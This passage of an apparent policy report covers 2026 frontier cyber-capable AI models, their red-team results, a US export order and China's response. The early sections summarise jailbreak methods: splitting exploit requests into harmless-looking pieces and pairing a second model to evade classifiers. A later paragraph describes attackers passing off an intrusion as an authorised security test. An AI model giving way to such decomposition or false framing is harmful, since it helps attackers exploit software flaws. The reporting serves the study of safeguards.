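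Fable 5's classifiers are a much bigger obstacle than those attackers faced. As late as February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without classifiers that blocked hacking requests, so in 2025 the group probably had to deceive only the model. Fable 5's classifiers also look at the whole conversation, and Anthropic weighted their training towards long tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. However, the next round of testing found that attacks split into harmless-looking pieces are still difficult to detect.

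### Test results since July

In September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model explains that anyone may now use it to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still blocks its use to look for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's task because defenders usually have the source. The model may also write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits. Every customer could therefore obtain much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get in June, less than three months earlier.

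This supports Anthropic's view that the June finding was minor. It also means the classifiers can target more dangerous requests. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5, though still more than Anthropic's Opus 5. In Anthropic's automated tests, it resisted attack about as well as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs tested the new model, Fable 5.1, for about 74 hours and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The firm found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 possible bypasses, and Anthropic judged that one of them was only permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that the policy allows, without revealing their purpose.

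Six of those ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such a model could do about as well alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible for documented flaws, which weaker models can often exploit, but less so for a new and difficult flaw, where Fable 5.1 might contribute the part the weaker model couldn't manage. A classifier can't detect a harmful plan from one harmless part of it, so Anthropic has to rely on monitoring to connect the parts. However, the second model may run somewhere Anthropic can't see.

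The other outside testers had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security firm Gray Swan aimed an automated attacker at 24 pieces of code with known flaws and got no working exploits. The firm also asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve attack or defence. Fable 5.1 gave useful answers to two, both from the second group.

All of these firms worked with Anthropic, which published the results. The UK institute's June result was the least favorable of the year, and its testers chose their own methods. A state could also spend far longer than Trajectory Labs' 74 hours. OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to compare because the computing time it spent searching for universal jailbreaks measures the company's effort, not how long an outsider would need to find one.

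Anthropic's main claim has also become slightly weaker. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not count as critical, though a state could well have the resources to look for one.

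Meanwhile, a bypass is becoming more valuable. In the test on Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying ability, restricted by classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the November version as the company's most capable model for technical work, so someone who got past its safeguards would probably gain more than Amazon's researchers could have in June.

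## Foreign governments: the US export order and China's response

The US Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 offline applied to foreigners, although the bypass that prompted it would have worked equally well for an American. The department used export law, which usually governs physical goods such as advanced chips, to restrict who could use a model running on Anthropic's servers. The order lasted 18 days, but it showed other governments that the United States could cut them off from American models within hours.

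### How the order worked in law

The US Commerce Department controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes rules on what needs a licence, but it can also privately notify one company that a particular export now needs one, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would require.

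Commerce relied on two provisions in its letter to Anthropic. One covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first use of the interim-control power against an AI model on sale. Anthropic now needed a licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere, and risked criminal and civil penalties for sharing without one.

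The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so an Indian engineer with a green card could see the same technology. Anthropic's staff on temporary visas also lost access. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

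To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality and residence status within hours. Opening an account takes little more than an email address, and users can easily disguise their location, as the R Street Institute points out. Identity checks would have taken time, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent US resident.

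Business customers were no easier to sort, because a company's software may send its employees' requests to a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every tool through which foreign staff might reach the two models. Anthropic probably had to block everyone to be sure of complying that evening.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

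The deemed export rule applies when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner. A customer who types a question and reads the answer may not have received the model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, the model's answers and any use of the model.

The weights are clearly technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's employees. The models' answers are a more promising target, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit might therefore count as technology, though most answers would not. But Commerce required a licence for the two models as a whole, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that it didn't single out any kind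 of answer.

The government's legal position looks weakest on use of the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had less reason to do so if existing law clearly covered remote use.

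The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version, which is possible but slow. The law still exempts compiled programs from the deemed export rule. The comparison may understate the problem, because by Anthropic's count Alibaba was collecting over a million answers a day from Claude. Even so, distillation would better justify limiting bulk use or banning particular companies than banning every foreigner.

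The scope of the order was also hard to justify. Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a provision about certain countries should cover customers in France or Japan. The regulations exempt software already widely available, which might have covered Fable 5, then on public sale, but probably not Mythos 5. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little time to rule on these questions.

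### The government's reasons

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to act. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse powerful models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

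This reasoning is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Officials learned nothing new about Mythos 5 from a way past Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with those safeguards already lifted. The order also didn't explicitly mention Mythos Preview, although that model had similar hacking ability and its classifiers blocked nothing. Techzine reports that some partners, including Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, kept using Mythos Preview throughout.

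Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), possibly because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

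Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but according to Sacks, it had already turned down a request.

Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, provided it came with outside risk assessments and protection against political favouritism. The private letter, which gave no technical detail, met neither condition. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked Commerce to lift the restrictions.

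### What the government restored, and to whom

Access returned in stages, and American organisations came first:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The order took effect | Nobody outside Anthropic had Fable 5 or Mythos 5; some partners kept Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | Commerce approved a list of trusted organisations | More than 100 US organisations could have Mythos 5 again |
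| 30 June | Commerce ended the licence requirement | Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirmed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 |

The June approval also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Without that exemption, each company would have had to separate its staff by nationality, which had helped make the original order unworkable. The government didn't explain how it had chosen the organisations. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew why everyone else was excluded.

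In the letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Foreign customers could therefore lose access even if Anthropic kept its commitments.

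Foreign defenders didn't get Mythos 5 as soon as the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for Glasswing's international partners and the remaining American ones. The foreign public could therefore use Fable 5 again before some foreign security agencies could use Mythos 5, the version intended for them.

### Which allies got access

Britain had the earliest known access of any foreign government, through the AI Security Institute's tests, which began in April. The tests helped the government understand the danger, but they did not repair the software that British hospitals and power companies use.

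Allies began to gain wider access in June, when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to roughly 150 new participants, which it did not name. Capital Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, lists 15 countries outside the United States, including Britain, Japan, France, Germany, India and South Korea. The new participants reportedly included NATO, ENISA and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The US export order came ten days after the expansion was announced, so some of the new participants may not have started work.

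ENISA seems to have been one of them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would be the first EU body to get Mythos. After the order, the agency learned that access was no longer possible. Techzine says ENISA had been invited, so it probably lost promised access rather than a working account. Constantin attributes the difference between ENISA and the partners that kept Mythos Preview to the export rule, not to which organisations deserved access more.

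On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Access came after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) notes that the agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

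Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, about two weeks before the Commission's announcement. Criminals could therefore download much of the capability Anthropic had restricted in April while the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no confirmed access to Anthropic's model. The export order caused only part of the delay in the EU's access, since it ended in June and the talks continued through the summer.

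The chair of Japan's banking lobby warned in June that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if AI models became a serious threat (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). By August, Japanese banks were working with Anthropic and Google to use leading models for defence (Amari, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, 2026). Banks can do much of this work with models on public sale, so the partnerships don't show that they had Mythos. The *Financial Times* list suggests that at least one Japanese organisation had joined Glasswing in June.

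### Whether exclusion pushes allies to build their own

Allies excluded from a restricted model still get some protection from it, because much of their software is American or open source. When Microsoft or Mozilla uses the model to find a flaw and then fixes it, users in allied countries can install the same update. Exclusion mainly affects software that foreign companies and governments write themselves, such as banking systems, public services and industrial controls. American partners have little reason to search that code and often have no access to it.

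The export order also raised concerns about Europe's dependence on American AI. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. Both reactions are understandable, since a European company that had built Fable 5 into its products lost it overnight because of an American dispute about safeguards.

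These statements are weak evidence that exclusion leads allies to build a rival to Mythos. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes many months to train, whereas the June order lasted under three weeks. ENISA kept negotiating with Anthropic and also obtained OpenAI's models. Other excluded defenders can download a Chinese open-weight model, which is cheaper than building their own. American restrictions may therefore make allies more dependent on Chinese developers before they lead to any European or Japanese alternative.

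### China's response

Twelve days after the order, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that other countries must not be the only ones to hold. He complained that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even see it. He argued that a domestic equivalent would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

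Zhou runs a security business that could benefit from such a project, but his complaint about unequal access is fair, because only Glasswing's American partners, not Chinese companies, could examine their own products with Mythos. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is less convincing. A state deters an attack by showing that it can retaliate, but it can't reveal a particular exploit without giving the other side a chance to fix the flaw. Victims often can't tell who attacked them, which also makes a threat of retaliation less credible. For China, a domestic Mythos would probably be more useful for finding flaws in its own software, or for spying, than for deterrence.

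In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or discuss China's own cyberattacks. Chen wrote that automated tools were making attacks cheaper and easier, and saw serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a similar warning in June.

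Chen proposed a different remedy. He criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. This argument suits China, whose developers release their models' weights for free, but it is in tension with his warning about hostile groups, because they can download those models too.

Hacking groups linked to the Chinese state are already using AI models rather than waiting for a domestic equivalent of Mythos. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes findings by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that these groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and develop malware. The number of attacks doesn't show how many succeeded, and TeamT5 sells protection against such groups. The finding is also little evidence for or against Forrester's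 forecast that states would race to use their hoarded zero-days, because scouting targets and developing malware don't require zero-days.

Lee also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July, in which a tool directed up to eight AI agents over four days. It mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test, as the group that misused Claude Code had done in 2025. The Israeli firm Dream, which analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. The attack took place before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the attackers did not need either model.

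### Chinese models said to rival Mythos

Reports that China had caught up appeared in June, well before the tests supported them. Mallett (2026) wrote in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that GLM-5.2 could detect flaws as well as Mythos, but attributed the claim to unnamed researchers and gave no test results. The UK's AI Security Institute later put GLM-5.2 several months behind the leading American models. Detection was also a poor basis for the comparison, since small public models could already find many of the flaws that Mythos found.

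The claim was much more accurate for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro later in the year, although the leading American models had moved ahead again by December.

### Whether China will keep publishing weights

These advances give Beijing a reason to reconsider its support for open weights. In July, Shen (2026) described a choice between security and an innovation strategy that has been crucial to China's technological race with the United States. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told her that China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Chinese companies and agencies also run vulnerable software, and a foreign criminal could use a Chinese model to attack them.

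Beijing already has some means of control. Public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued a new framework that lists "loss of control" as a core risk, though it is guidance, not law. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's filter suggest that both developers saw a risk in publishing.

None of this stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in August or Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro in November, and Chen's September article favoured openness. If Beijing did restrict open-weight releases, it could slow the spread of hacking ability more than any American export order. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 in these tests were Chinese, so a restriction would cut off the main source of new ones, although it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

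### Whether restriction speeds up foreign development

Zhou's speech is evidence that restriction gives China a motive to build its own Mythos, but weaker evidence that restriction makes China build one sooner. Chinese developers already had strong commercial reasons to match the best American models at programming, and a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking.

The capability lag, a rough measure, shows no clear acceleration so far. The UK institute's July estimate of the lag was shorter than its figure for 2025, but the models it was based on were probably well into development before Anthropic restricted anything, and K3.1 Pro's lag at network attacks later fell within the same range. GLM-5.3's quick progress at exploit writing could indicate acceleration, but there is no earlier lag for that skill to compare it with. The evidence covers only eight months, however,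 and a government programme that began in response to Mythos might take longer to produce a model.

Restriction also takes something away from foreign developers. Unrestricted sale of Mythos Preview would have given those who distil American models a better teacher.

Kate Koren, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a former Commerce official, made a more careful version of the argument, saying that China was more likely to catch up the longer the United States lacked a system for approving wide releases. On this view, restriction slows American developers rather than speeding up Chinese ones. The June order alone can't have slowed them much, since 18 days is short compared with a lag of several months and Anthropic could keep developing other models. Repeated orders would matter more, especially if they kept foreign researchers away from the models they work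 on. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American companies to hire the foreign talent their progress depends on.
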